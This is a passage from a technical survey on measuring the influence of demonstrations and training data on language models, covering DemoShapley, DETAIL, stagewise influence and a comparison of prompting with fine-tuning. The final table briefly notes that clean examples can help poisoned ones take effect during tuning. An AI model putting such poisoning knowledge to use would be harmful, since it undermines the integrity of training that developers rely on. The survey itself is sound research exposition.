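Qiu and colleagues varied the position of 24 altered film reviews among 32 demonstrations:

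| Model | Altered reviews first | In the middle | Last | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.1% | 74.8% | 77.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.8% | 93.5% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They conclude from Llama 2 7B that smaller models give more weight to the demonstrations nearest the query. But the other two small models did worst when the altered reviews were furthest from the query. Some of these differences may be noise. With 24 altered reviews in random positions, Llama 2 7B scored 88.2% in this experiment but 80.3% in the main one, although the set-up seems to have been the same. The safest conclusion is that the order of demonstrations can matter a lot for small models, in ways that are hard to predict, and hardly affects a large model on an easy task.

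### Averaging over many prompts

The simplest way to value a demonstration is to remove it from one prompt and measure the change, called its leave-one-out effect. But if the other demonstrations provide the same information, this effect is small, just as with redundant training documents. *DETAIL* ranked 20 demonstrations, four of which had wrong labels, by their leave-one-out effect. The ranking identified the mislabeled ones hardly better than chance.

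Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, instead test many random subsets of demonstrations. They follow Feldman and Zhang's subset design, but use each subset as a prompt rather than as training data. A demonstration's influence is the average accuracy of prompts that include it minus the average accuracy of prompts that don't.

CondAcc, a method from *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022), uses only the first of these averages. If all demonstrations appear equally often in the same set of prompts, the two methods still rank them identically, because a higher average with a demonstration means a lower average without it.

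Chang and Jia also fit datamodels, with one weight for each demonstration. They used both methods to select a stable subset of the training data, where even prompts made of randomly chosen demonstrations work well. Across five tasks and two models, sampling demonstrations from this subset instead of all the data improved average accuracy by 7.7% with CondAcc and 6.3% with datamodels. The selected examples were neither especially varied nor especially easy for the model to predict, although earlier work had recommended both properties.

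### DemoShapley

The methods above use prompts of a fixed length. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value to also average over different lengths and orders. It starts with only the task instruction, adds randomly drawn demonstrations one at a time, and skips changes in accuracy that are too small. It repeats this with new draws and orders until each demonstration's average credit settles. A variant, Beta-DemoShapley, gives more weight to changes in short prompts, where a single demonstration usually has more effect.

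In one test, Xie and colleagues chose demonstrations from a set of film reviews and used them to classify the sentiment of financial news. The model was GPT-J, an older one with 6 billion parameters, which scored 55.3% without demonstrations:

| Selection | 16 demonstrations | 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| Leave-one-out | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Influence (Nguyen and Wong) | 62.2% | 62.0% |
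| CondAcc | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| DemoShapley | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| Beta-DemoShapley | 66.3% | 65.5% |

DemoShapley beat random selection by 12.0 and 10.6 points. On yes-or-no questions from a modified test set, its lead was only 0.6 points with 16 demonstrations and 5.1 with 32. The scores have no error bars, so small gaps between methods may mean little. Influence and CondAcc, which should give nearly the same ranking, differ by up to 1.2 points in the table.

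The choice of model matters too. Xie and colleagues didn't use GPT-3.5 Turbo for this test because the order of the demonstrations hardly changed its predictions. They also found that adding too many demonstrations could lower accuracy, even if each had a positive score.

### An influence function for prompts

All of these methods have to run the model on many prompts. *DETAIL* calculates scores from a single run over the demonstrations and the query. It builds on a theory that transformers learn from a prompt by carrying out something like gradient descent inside their layers. The method doesn't look for this hidden process, but fits a small model of its own in its place:

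1. Run the language model on the prompt. For each demonstration and for the query, take the list of numbers m that represents the text at the last token before the label, in a middle layer.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts each label y as m · β, with a penalty λ on large values of β.
3. Apply the influence function to β instead of the language model's parameters.

For Llama 2 7B, m has only 4,096 entries, so the linear model's Hessian is small enough to invert directly. Randomly projecting m to 1,000 entries makes the inversion even faster.

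Suppose five demonstrations have the same representation, m = 1. Four have the label +1 and one has the wrong label, −1. Without a penalty, the best β is the average label, 0.6. If the loss is (β − y)², the gradient is −0.8 for a correct demonstration and 3.2 for the wrong one, and the curvature is 2. A query with the same representation and the label +1 also has a gradient of −0.8. Each correct demonstration therefore gets a score of (−0.8 × −0.8)/2 = 0.32, and the wrong one gets (−0.8 × 3.2)/2 = −1.28.

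The method can also score a demonstration's influence on itself. This self-influence is 0.32 for a correctly labeled demonstration and 5.12 for the mislabeled one, so a high score is a sign of a wrong label. In the test with four wrong labels among 20, using self-influence to find them was far more reliable than leave-one-out and about ten times faster.

The researchers dropped 10 of 20 demonstrations and measured accuracy on 120 new queries. Choosing which 10 to drop by their scores, rather than at random, raised accuracy by 9.3 points on telling subjective from objective sentences, by 13.8 and 9.8 on two sets of film reviews, and by 3.3 on news topics. Calculating the scores took 5 to 10 seconds, compared with 12 to 17 minutes for datamodels.

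They also used self-influence to reorder the demonstrations, which raised Vicuna's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points on three tasks. But they used a different rule for turning scores into an order on one of the tasks, and they had based the rules on the positions where a wrong label did the least damage, so it's unclear which rule would suit a new task.

### Using one model's scores on another

DETAIL needs access to a model's internal representations, so it can't score demonstrations directly on a closed commercial model. The researchers instead calculated the scores with Vicuna 7B and used them to choose demonstrations for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's accuracy across four tasks averaged 71.5% with these demonstrations, compared with 53.6% with randomly chosen ones. Each of the 20 trials had only 20 test questions, but a gap of 17.9 points is too large to be due to chance.

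Vicuna's scores may help GPT-3.5 mostly by identifying wrong labels, which hurt many models. When three demonstrations had wrong labels, reordering the demonstrations by Vicuna's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.2 to 3.2 points. When all the labels were correct, reordering changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by between −0.7 and +0.8 points, although the same method still helped Vicuna.

Other kinds of harm seem to depend more on the model. The altered film reviews lowered Llama 2 7B's performance by 43 points but did not lower Llama 3.1 70B's, so scores from the first model would poorly predict what harms the second.

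### Finding the decisive example

Valuation methods estimate which demonstrations are useful in general, but explaining a particular answer requires knowing which one the model relied on. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts in which a single example shows which rule applies. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling them. An example that turns "vvv" into "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two.

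They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks of this kind and a simpler task of looking up a value. Then they tested whether methods ranked the decisive example first among ten, using only questions the model answered correctly.

Erasure, which hides one example from the model and measures how much the answer's probability falls, generally worked best. Yet for Gemma 2 2B, it ranked the decisive example first in only 50% to 56% of cases on four of the five tasks, and in 92% on the fifth, adding or doubling.

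This is partly because models default to certain rules. In one task, the answer depends either on a sentence's verb ("like" or "love") or on what the sentence mentions (a city or an animal). Without the decisive example, Gemma 2 2B always based its answer on the verb. When the verb was the correct rule, the decisive example therefore had little influence, because the model would have answered correctly without it.

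Erasure is arguably right in such cases, even though the test counts them as errors, because the example supports the answer but didn't cause it. But favourite rules don't explain all of erasure's errors. In another task, the model's preference was much weaker, and erasure still found the decisive example only 51% of the time.

Gradients are an alternative that takes less computation. The gradient norm measures how steeply the gap between the two candidate answers' probabilities changes as the numbers representing a token change. Ye and colleagues added up the norms of each example's tokens. This sum usually did better than two more elaborate gradient methods and than attention weights, which describe how much a model draws on each token. But a norm is never negative, so it can't show whether an example helped or harmed. It also tended to work less well on larger models. Asking the model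 to name the most informative example worked better on larger models, but only for some tasks.

### Finding the decisive word

In *RIFT* (October 2026), Jin, Dong and Li tried to identify the individual words that an answer depends on. Their prompts contained lists of records or Wikipedia paragraphs rather than demonstrations. They took 12 words in each prompt, replaced each one twice with a random alternative, and measured how much the answer's score changed.

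RIFT estimates this effect from the attention weights of a single run. It treats the model as a network of wires in which a stronger attention weight means a lower resistance. A word's information has to travel through every layer to the position where the answer appears. Moving to another position in a layer adds a resistance of 2 divided by the attention weight, so a weight of 0.5 adds 4 and a weight of 0.02 adds 100. Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2. RIFT finds the route with the lowest total resistance, and a lower total means a higher score.

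The scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with the measured effects. In the Wikipedia paragraphs, RIFT ranked the word that contained the answer first in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for the other. Two older attention methods did so in at most 13. One of them, attention flow, mainly reflected how early a word came. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, it ranked the words in exactly the order they appeared.

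These correlations are for the size of the effect, regardless of direction. For the signed effect, which shows whether a word made the answer more or less likely, they fell to between 0.29 and 0.47. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, the prompts had at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. For Wikipedia, Jin and colleagues also counted only questions that the model answered correctly. RIFT is therefore good at finding a word that a small model copies, but it hasn't yet been shown to find the demonstration that taught a model a rule.

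### Many demonstrations

A single demonstration usually matters less in a longer prompt. This is why Beta-DemoShapley gives more weight to short prompts, and why altering eight of the 32 film reviews in a prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B by only 1.5 points.

The decisive example doesn't necessarily get harder to find as a prompt gets more examples. When Ye and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 50 and 100, gradient methods applied to Gemma 2 2B found the decisive one about as often as before or more often, although a random guess was less likely to be right. Asking the model which example was decisive became less reliable as the prompt grew.

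A model can also predict well from many demonstrations without being able to state the rule behind them. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models often predicted new labels accurately but described the rule badly, usually by including irrelevant attributes. Letting them reason first didn't reliably help. Training them on both tasks together greatly improved their descriptions and left their predictions about as accurate as before.

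## How influence differs between pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Unlike a demonstration in a prompt, which acts on a finished model, a training example acts on a model that is still changing. The same example can therefore help at one point in training and do harm at another. In the MATES trials, influence scores from one checkpoint predicted those from another poorly, which suggests this effect, though some of the mismatch was probably noise.

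### When a helpful example turns harmful

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer network on eight animals and plants. The input identifies the item, and the network has to produce a list of its features. It learns in stages, first separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Training on the dog helps the network with the sparrow while it is learning what an animal is, but makes it worse at the sparrow while it is learning to tell mammals from birds.

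The gradients explain why. The first layer gives each item an internal representation, using separate weights for each item, and the second layer turns that representation into features. A step on the dog can therefore change the output for the sparrow only through the second layer, by an amount proportional to

(dog's errors · sparrow's errors) × (dog's representation · sparrow's representation)

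where an error is the desired output minus the actual one. Suppose the features are "can move", "has fur" and "has feathers", and the network represents both animals in the same way. If it outputs zero for everything, the errors are (1, 1, 0) for the dog and (1, 0, 1) for the sparrow. Their product is 1, so the dog is helpful.

Once the network has learned the average animal, it outputs 1, ½ and ½ for both. The remaining errors are (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), and their dot product is −½. A training step that raises the fur output for the dog now raises it for the sparrow too. This continues until the network represents the two animals differently.

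Lee and colleagues measured these changes by estimating influence with the Bayesian method based on covariances, deriving it from the network's equations, and retraining the network without each item. All three methods gave curves with similar shapes. The match between the Bayesian and retraining curves is weaker evidence because the researchers chose the settings of the Bayesian estimate to fit the retraining results, but the derived curves didn't depend on those settings.

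They also removed the dog for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt the network's learning of the cat most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. The critical moment came earlier for the sparrow.

This is a problem for methods such as TracIn and SOURCE, which add up an example's influence over the whole run. If the dog helps at one stage and harms at another, its total may be close to zero. That total could be an accurate estimate of the overall effect and still hide two strong effects on how the network learned.

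### Peaks at a transition

The Bayesian method also predicts when influence should be largest. Suppose that a share p of the models it samples around a checkpoint has already learned some new distinction and the others have not. The covariance between the losses on z and q is then the average covariance within the two groups plus an extra term:

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on z) × (change in loss on q)

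If learning the distinction lowers both losses by 1 nat, the extra term is 0.25 when half of the models have learned it, and zero before and after the transition. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak should be highest for the examples whose loss changes the most. If the transition lowers one loss and raises the other, the extra term is negative.

This argument treats training as an ideal Bayesian process, but real models learn by gradient steps. Lee and colleagues describe the lack of a connection between the two as the main theoretical gap in their work.

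Researchers studied how influence between tokens changed during training in the 14-million-parameter model of Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They sorted tokens by their role in the text and averaged the influence between each pair of roles. Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as opening brackets, improved the model's predictions of closing ones, and vice versa. This effect soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart.

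Another role was the induction pattern, in which a pair of tokens appears for at least the second time. If a text mentions "Zorald Pfaff" and "Zorald" appears again later, a model can predict "Pfaff" by copying. Influence between such tokens began to strengthen around step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps and then fell. Earlier research had found the copying circuit in Pythia models forming and weakening at roughly the same times.

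### Text that builds the ability to use a prompt

One explanation of in-context learning is induction heads, attention components that copy from earlier in the text. Training on text with repeated patterns may therefore be one source of a model's ability to learn from demonstrations.

Lee and colleagues tracked how these heads formed in a second 14-million-parameter model, using checkpoints from every 100 steps. In each test sequence, the first half was random tokens and the second half repeated them. Influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply just after the heads began to form, while influence between the first halves did not. No two sequences shared any tokens, so word overlap cannot explain the rise. Training on one repetition would help with another because both require the same copying.

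They then intervened in the training of a model with 3 million parameters. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at a different point each time. Without intervention, the heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or kept stable ones from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 made little difference, and extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000.

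The same examples helped or harmed the same ability, depending on when they got the extra weight. All the runs used the same starting parameters and data order, so the intervention caused the differences. But another starting point might shift the windows or even change the pattern. The researchers also measured copying, which is simpler than learning a new task from demonstrations.

### Text that moves a model towards its final state

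Pretraining has no single query, and a text's influence on one query may not represent its influence on the model as a whole. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid choosing a query by using the finished model as the target. They define the contribution of a training step as

contribution = squared distance to the final parameters before the step − squared distance after it

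Suppose a model with two parameters is at (0, 0) and will end up at (3, 4). A step to (1, 0) reduces the squared distance to the final parameters from 25 to 20, so the step contributes 5. Over a whole run, the contributions add up to the squared distance between the starting and final parameters. To split a step among its examples, Nishida and colleagues assume plain gradient steps and treat all the examples between two saved checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the earlier checkpoint.

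The analysis covered 18 training runs of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Before step 70,000, at most about 1% of the sampled texts moved the model away from its final parameters, compared with 8% to 10% near the end. Some of this increase is expected, because a model close to its final parameters can easily overshoot them.

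Contributions also varied with the type of text. In the middle of training, the share of the (rescaled) contributions from the hardest-to-predict fifth of the texts rose from 20% to about 25%, and the share from the easiest fifth fell to about 15%. In the first half of the run, science and computing texts were common among the lowest 5% of contributions. Later they became more common among the highest 5%, while books and literature became more common among the lowest. The pattern was similar across model sizes and random seeds, except in one run that earlier researchers had identified as faulty.

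Developers often add more maths and code towards the end of pretraining, and Nishida and colleagues see their results as some support for this practice. The support is indirect, since nobody trained a model on a different mixture to test whether it improved. Distance between parameters is also a poor proxy for how a model behaves, as the comparison of ordinary and dangerous fine-tuning data showed.

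The ranking also depends on the target. Using step 140,000 as the end point instead of the last step left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997, but much earlier end points gave very different rankings. When Nishida and colleagues used the loss on texts from one subject as the target instead of the final parameters, with a score like TracIn's, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. Early in training, texts about the chosen subject were strongly overrepresented among the highest scores. The finding that science texts help late in training therefore describes how this run reached its final parameters, and it may not hold for a particular ability.

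The estimates are also least reliable early in training. For the smallest model, the researchers replayed three stretches of training to calculate the contributions exactly. The estimated and exact rankings correlated at 0.59 early in the run, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

### From pretraining text to a tuned model's answer

Most people use models that developers have tuned after pretraining. In the OLMo insertion experiment, the average effect of a pretraining document mostly persisted through this tuning, but a document's effect before tuning only weakly predicted its effect afterwards. Tracing a tuned model's answer to pretraining text therefore requires some account of which documents' effects tuning preserves.

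Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, extend the influence function to two stages. Giving a pretraining example z extra weight ε moves the pretrained parameters θ_pt by about −ε H_pt⁻¹ g_z, as before. To link these to the tuned parameters, Bao and colleagues treat fine-tuning as if it minimised

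fine-tuning loss + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

The second term pulls the tuned model towards the pretrained one. At the minimum, the gradient of the sum is zero. If the pretrained parameters move by Δ_pt, the gradient stays at zero only if the tuned parameters move by a Δ_ft that satisfies

H_ft Δ_ft + α(Δ_ft − Δ_pt) = 0, and so Δ_ft = α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ Δ_pt

where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Apart from the constant α, which doesn't affect rankings, the score is therefore

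score(z, q) = g_q · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ g_z

The formula takes the query's gradient from the tuned model and the example's gradient from the pretrained one. It therefore works even if the developers replaced the output layer, for instance to turn a language model into a classifier.

A fraction α/(h + α) of the pretraining effect carries over along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature h. This fraction falls from nearly 1, where the fine-tuning data hardly constrain the model, towards 0 as they constrain it more tightly.

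In the two-parameter example, H_pt⁻¹ g_z was (0.5, 2), g_q was (1, −1), and the score was −1.5. If α is 1 and the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0 along the first parameter and 9 along the second, the example's full effect on the first parameter carries over, but only a tenth of its effect on the second does. The score (with α included) becomes 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, so an example that was harmful for the pretrained model is now helpful for the tuned one.

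In practice, fine-tuning doesn't usually include such a penalty, and the tuned model stays close to the pretrained one mostly because fine-tuning is short. In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, the parameter vector had moved by at most 8% of its original length. That makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't show whether short fine-tuning preserves the same directions as the penalty would.

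They then tested the method on BLOOMZ, a tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking it questions such as where a person was born and ranking sentences that might state the answer. With small damping constants, the two-stage score found the right sentences more often than BM25, representation similarity, a gradient product or an influence function that used only the tuned model. With a larger constant, its advantage over the gradient product and the tuned-model influence function mostly disappeared, and even the best results were far from perfect.

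Nobody retrained BLOOM to check the scores, and the ranked sentences came from a dataset separate from its pretraining data. Bao and colleagues found that 96.81% of the answers appeared in the pretraining data, but an answer such as "Paris" can appear in text that doesn't state the fact. A method also scores better on this test when it ranks sentences that state the fact highly, although removal experiments had shown that such sentences are only part of what teaches a model the fact.

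One of their examples shows the difference between causing an answer and supporting it. Dolly, a tuned model with about 3 billion parameters, answered that fortune cookies came from China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest influence score, fortune cookies are not a tradition in China, and bakers in Kyoto made a very similar cookie in the 19th century. The article might still have strengthened the link between the cookies and China, since it mentions both. But the researchers scored only articles similar in meaning to the query, so the top article would have been about a related subject regardless of how well the score worked.

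### Does a prompt act like training?

According to a theory from 2022 and 2023, prompts and training data influence a model in more similar ways than they appear to, because a model that reads demonstrations carries out something like gradient descent inside its layers. The match with gradient descent is exact in one simple case.

Suppose the demonstrations are pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i), and the task is to predict y for a new x_q. A linear model predicts w·x and starts at w = 0. One gradient step on the total squared error, ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)², gives

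w = η Σ y_i x_i, and so the prediction is η Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

An attention layer compares the query with every earlier position and adds up what it reads there, weighted by how well each position matches. In linear attention, the weight is simply the dot product. If the layer matches on x and reads y, its output is

Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

which is the same prediction apart from the learning rate, and the layer's weights can supply that factor. For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, with η = 0.2, the gradient step gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6. The attention layer gets there by adding 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2 from the first demonstration and 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 4.8 from the second. Further layers can carry out further steps.

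If language models worked like this, the influence of each demonstration would be one term in a sum, with no need to estimate anything. There are several reasons to doubt that they do:

- Standard attention isn't linear. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one, so a new demonstration takes weight away from the others.
- The equations show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that pretraining on ordinary text produces them.
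- Each label multiplies its term in the sum, so random labels should largely cancel out. Yet Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels cost models little accuracy.
- A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, while the order of demonstrations can matter a lot for small models.

These objections apply to the exact result. A weaker version of the theory, in which a model fits some internal predictor to the demonstrations, is harder to rule out. *DETAIL* got useful scores by fitting a linear model to a language model's internal representations, but that method works even if the language model does nothing similar itself.

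### The same examples used both ways

A more practical comparison puts the same examples in the prompt of one copy of a model and fine-tunes another copy on them. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 494 million parameters, on six simple tasks. Without examples it was right only 0.3% of the time, usually because it copied the input. They tested four kinds of fine-tuning: changing all the weights, LoRA, a minimal "rank-1" update that trains only about 5,800 numbers, and context distillation, which trains the model to predict without the examples what it predicted with them in the prompt. They varied the number of example pairs for the prompt and the first three methods, with these average accuracies:

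| Pairs | In the prompt | All weights | LoRA | Rank-1 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.3% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 88.6% |

One pair in the prompt gave 42.4%, and eight pairs gave 85.1%. Prompting thus works better than fine-tuning when there are few examples, but it gained almost nothing from the last 16, while LoRA and full fine-tuning were still improving. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning, because Skianis and Likas used 30 additional labelled items to choose its settings, such as the learning rate.

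The close averages hide large differences between tasks. With 16 pairs, the results of the main experiment were:

| Task | In the prompt | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 93.6% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Capitals | 97.0% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Past tense | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| English to French | 86.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| Doubling a number | 80.6% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| Adding 7 | 83.9% | 67.4% | 81.7% |

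Prompting did clearly better than fine-tuning on capitals and translation, where the model has to recall something it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning did much better on doubling. The 67.4% for adding 7 is the least certain figure, since it varied by about 20 points between the three sets of examples.

On seven harder tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 84.6% with 16 pairs in the prompt, 82.0% with the rank-1 update and 76.9% with LoRA. Skianis and Likas ran these tests with only one set of examples. The models can mostly do all of these tasks once they know what the task is, so the comparison doesn't cover learning something new.

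After fine-tuning, the skill depended on the prompt's wording. Models fine-tuned on prompts that began with "Input:" fell to between 48% and 62% when the prompts switched to a question-and-answer format, while the model given demonstrations in its prompt stayed at 89%. On five further wordings, the fine-tuned models scored 17% to 30% and the prompted model 80%. But the demonstrations for those five also used the new wording, so they showed the model how to respond to it.

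Unlike demonstrations in a prompt, fine-tuning also had a lasting negative effect on performance on other tasks. When prompted with 16 demonstrations of one of the other five tasks, the fine-tuned models scored 7 to 13 points lower on average than the original model.

### Same answers by different routes

Skianis and Likas also checked whether the two kinds of learning have similar effects inside the model. They measured how the 16 demonstrations and fine-tuning each shifted the model's internal representation of the query. The cosine similarity between the two shifts, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, averaged 0.41 to 0.54 over the layers that fine-tuning affected and 0.72 to 0.82 after the last layer.

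The prompted and fine-tuned models gave the same output 81% to 83% of the time, mostly because both were right. When the prompted model made a mistake, the fine-tuned ones made the same mistake in only 13% to 18% of cases. The two methods seem to reach similar answers by different processes. This is only weak evidence against the gradient-descent theory, because that theory concerns steps on some internal predictor rather than on the model's own weights.

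A prompt's effect can nevertheless be turned into a change of weights. Skianis and Likas gave the 16 pairs to four of the strongest current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which could inspect the small model and overwrite its weights but not calculate gradients. In 89 of 138 runs, the main strategy was to measure or estimate the average shift that demonstrations cause, known as a task vector, and write it into the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed only about 8,500 of the 494 million parameters, and the small model then averaged 88.5% without demonstrations, counting only finished runs.

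About half of the runs checked used extra examples that the stronger model had made up. With only the 16 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 79.5% on one set of examples, below all the fine-tuning methods. A simple script that automatically added the task vector scored 84% on opposites and 90% on capitals, but 37.5% on translation and close to 0% on the two arithmetic tasks. Adding a fixed vector may be enough to make the model do the right task, but doubling a number seems to need something more. The script might also have done better with more tuning.

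### Choosing training data by its effect in a prompt

If good demonstrations were also good training examples, developers could score instruction data by running a model on prompts, without computing gradients. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, score each example by how much it helps a model with related instructions when it is the only demonstration in the prompt.

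They measure the difficulty of an instruction as

difficulty = perplexity of the answer given the instruction / perplexity of the answer alone

For each candidate example, the method finds similar instructions, divides them into groups, and picks the most complex one from each group as a test. The candidate's influence on a test is how much the test's difficulty falls when the candidate is added to the prompt. This fall is multiplied by (1 − cosine similarity)/2, so tests that differ more from the candidate count for more. If a candidate lowers a test's difficulty from 0.8 to 0.7 and their similarity is 0.6, it scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The same fall on a test with a similarity of 0.2 counts twice as much, because the benefit is less likely to come from near-identical content. The final score is the average over the tests.

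Han and Huang then fine-tuned two models on the highest-scoring 10% of two instruction datasets, skipping examples too similar to those already chosen. A language model compared the answers with those of a model tuned on all the data. The score is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so anything above 1 beats the full dataset:

| Selection of 10% | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | Mistral 7B, WizardLM |
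|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most difficult examples | 1.198 | 1.248 | 1.186 | 1.294 |
| Earlier prompt-based method (NUGGETS) | 1.133 | 1.201 | 1.133 | 1.249 |
| Han and Huang | 1.215 | 1.261 | 1.169 | 1.308 |

NUGGETS tests every candidate on the same fixed set of tasks, and the tailored tests did better in all four cases. But they did only slightly better than picking difficult examples, and in one case they did worse. The comparison also lacks the most important baseline, a random 10% of the data. In the *LESS* trials, a random 5% sometimes beat the full dataset, so beating the full dataset is not strong evidence that the selected examples were especially good.

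Difficult examples weren't generally the most influential demonstrations. The most difficult 10% of examples and the most influential 10% overlapped by 10.1% on one dataset and 14.4% on the other, compared with 10% expected by chance. The abstract describes the relationship between difficulty and influence as negative, but the correlations in the analysis are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26. Either way, an example's difficulty is a poor predictor of how well it works in a prompt. It is still unknown whether an example's effect in a prompt predicts its effect in training, and finding out would require comparing the two for the same individual examples.

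### The three stages side by side

The sizes in the last row come from different measurements, so the figure for pretraining isn't directly comparable with the other two.

| | Pretraining | Instruction and preference tuning | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | The parameters, or a small set of added weights | The text in front of the query |
| How long the effect lasts | It fades with more training, but much of it can survive later tuning | Until further training overrides it | As long as the example stays in the prompt |
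| Dependence on order | An example can be helpful at one stage and harmful at another | Researchers have studied this less; scores from separate runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 | Large for some small models, and hard to predict |
| Dependence on other examples | Duplicates make a single document almost redundant | Clean examples can help poisoned ones take effect | A demonstration's effect changes with the rest of the prompt |
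| How exactly researchers can measure it | As an average over many inserted texts, or by retraining small models | For groups of examples, by retraining several times | Almost exactly for one prompt, by running the model again |
| Typical size | One exposure lowered a document's own perplexity by about 2% | 16 pairs raised accuracy on six simple tasks from 0.3% to about 87% | One pair raised it to 42%, and 16 pairs to 89% |
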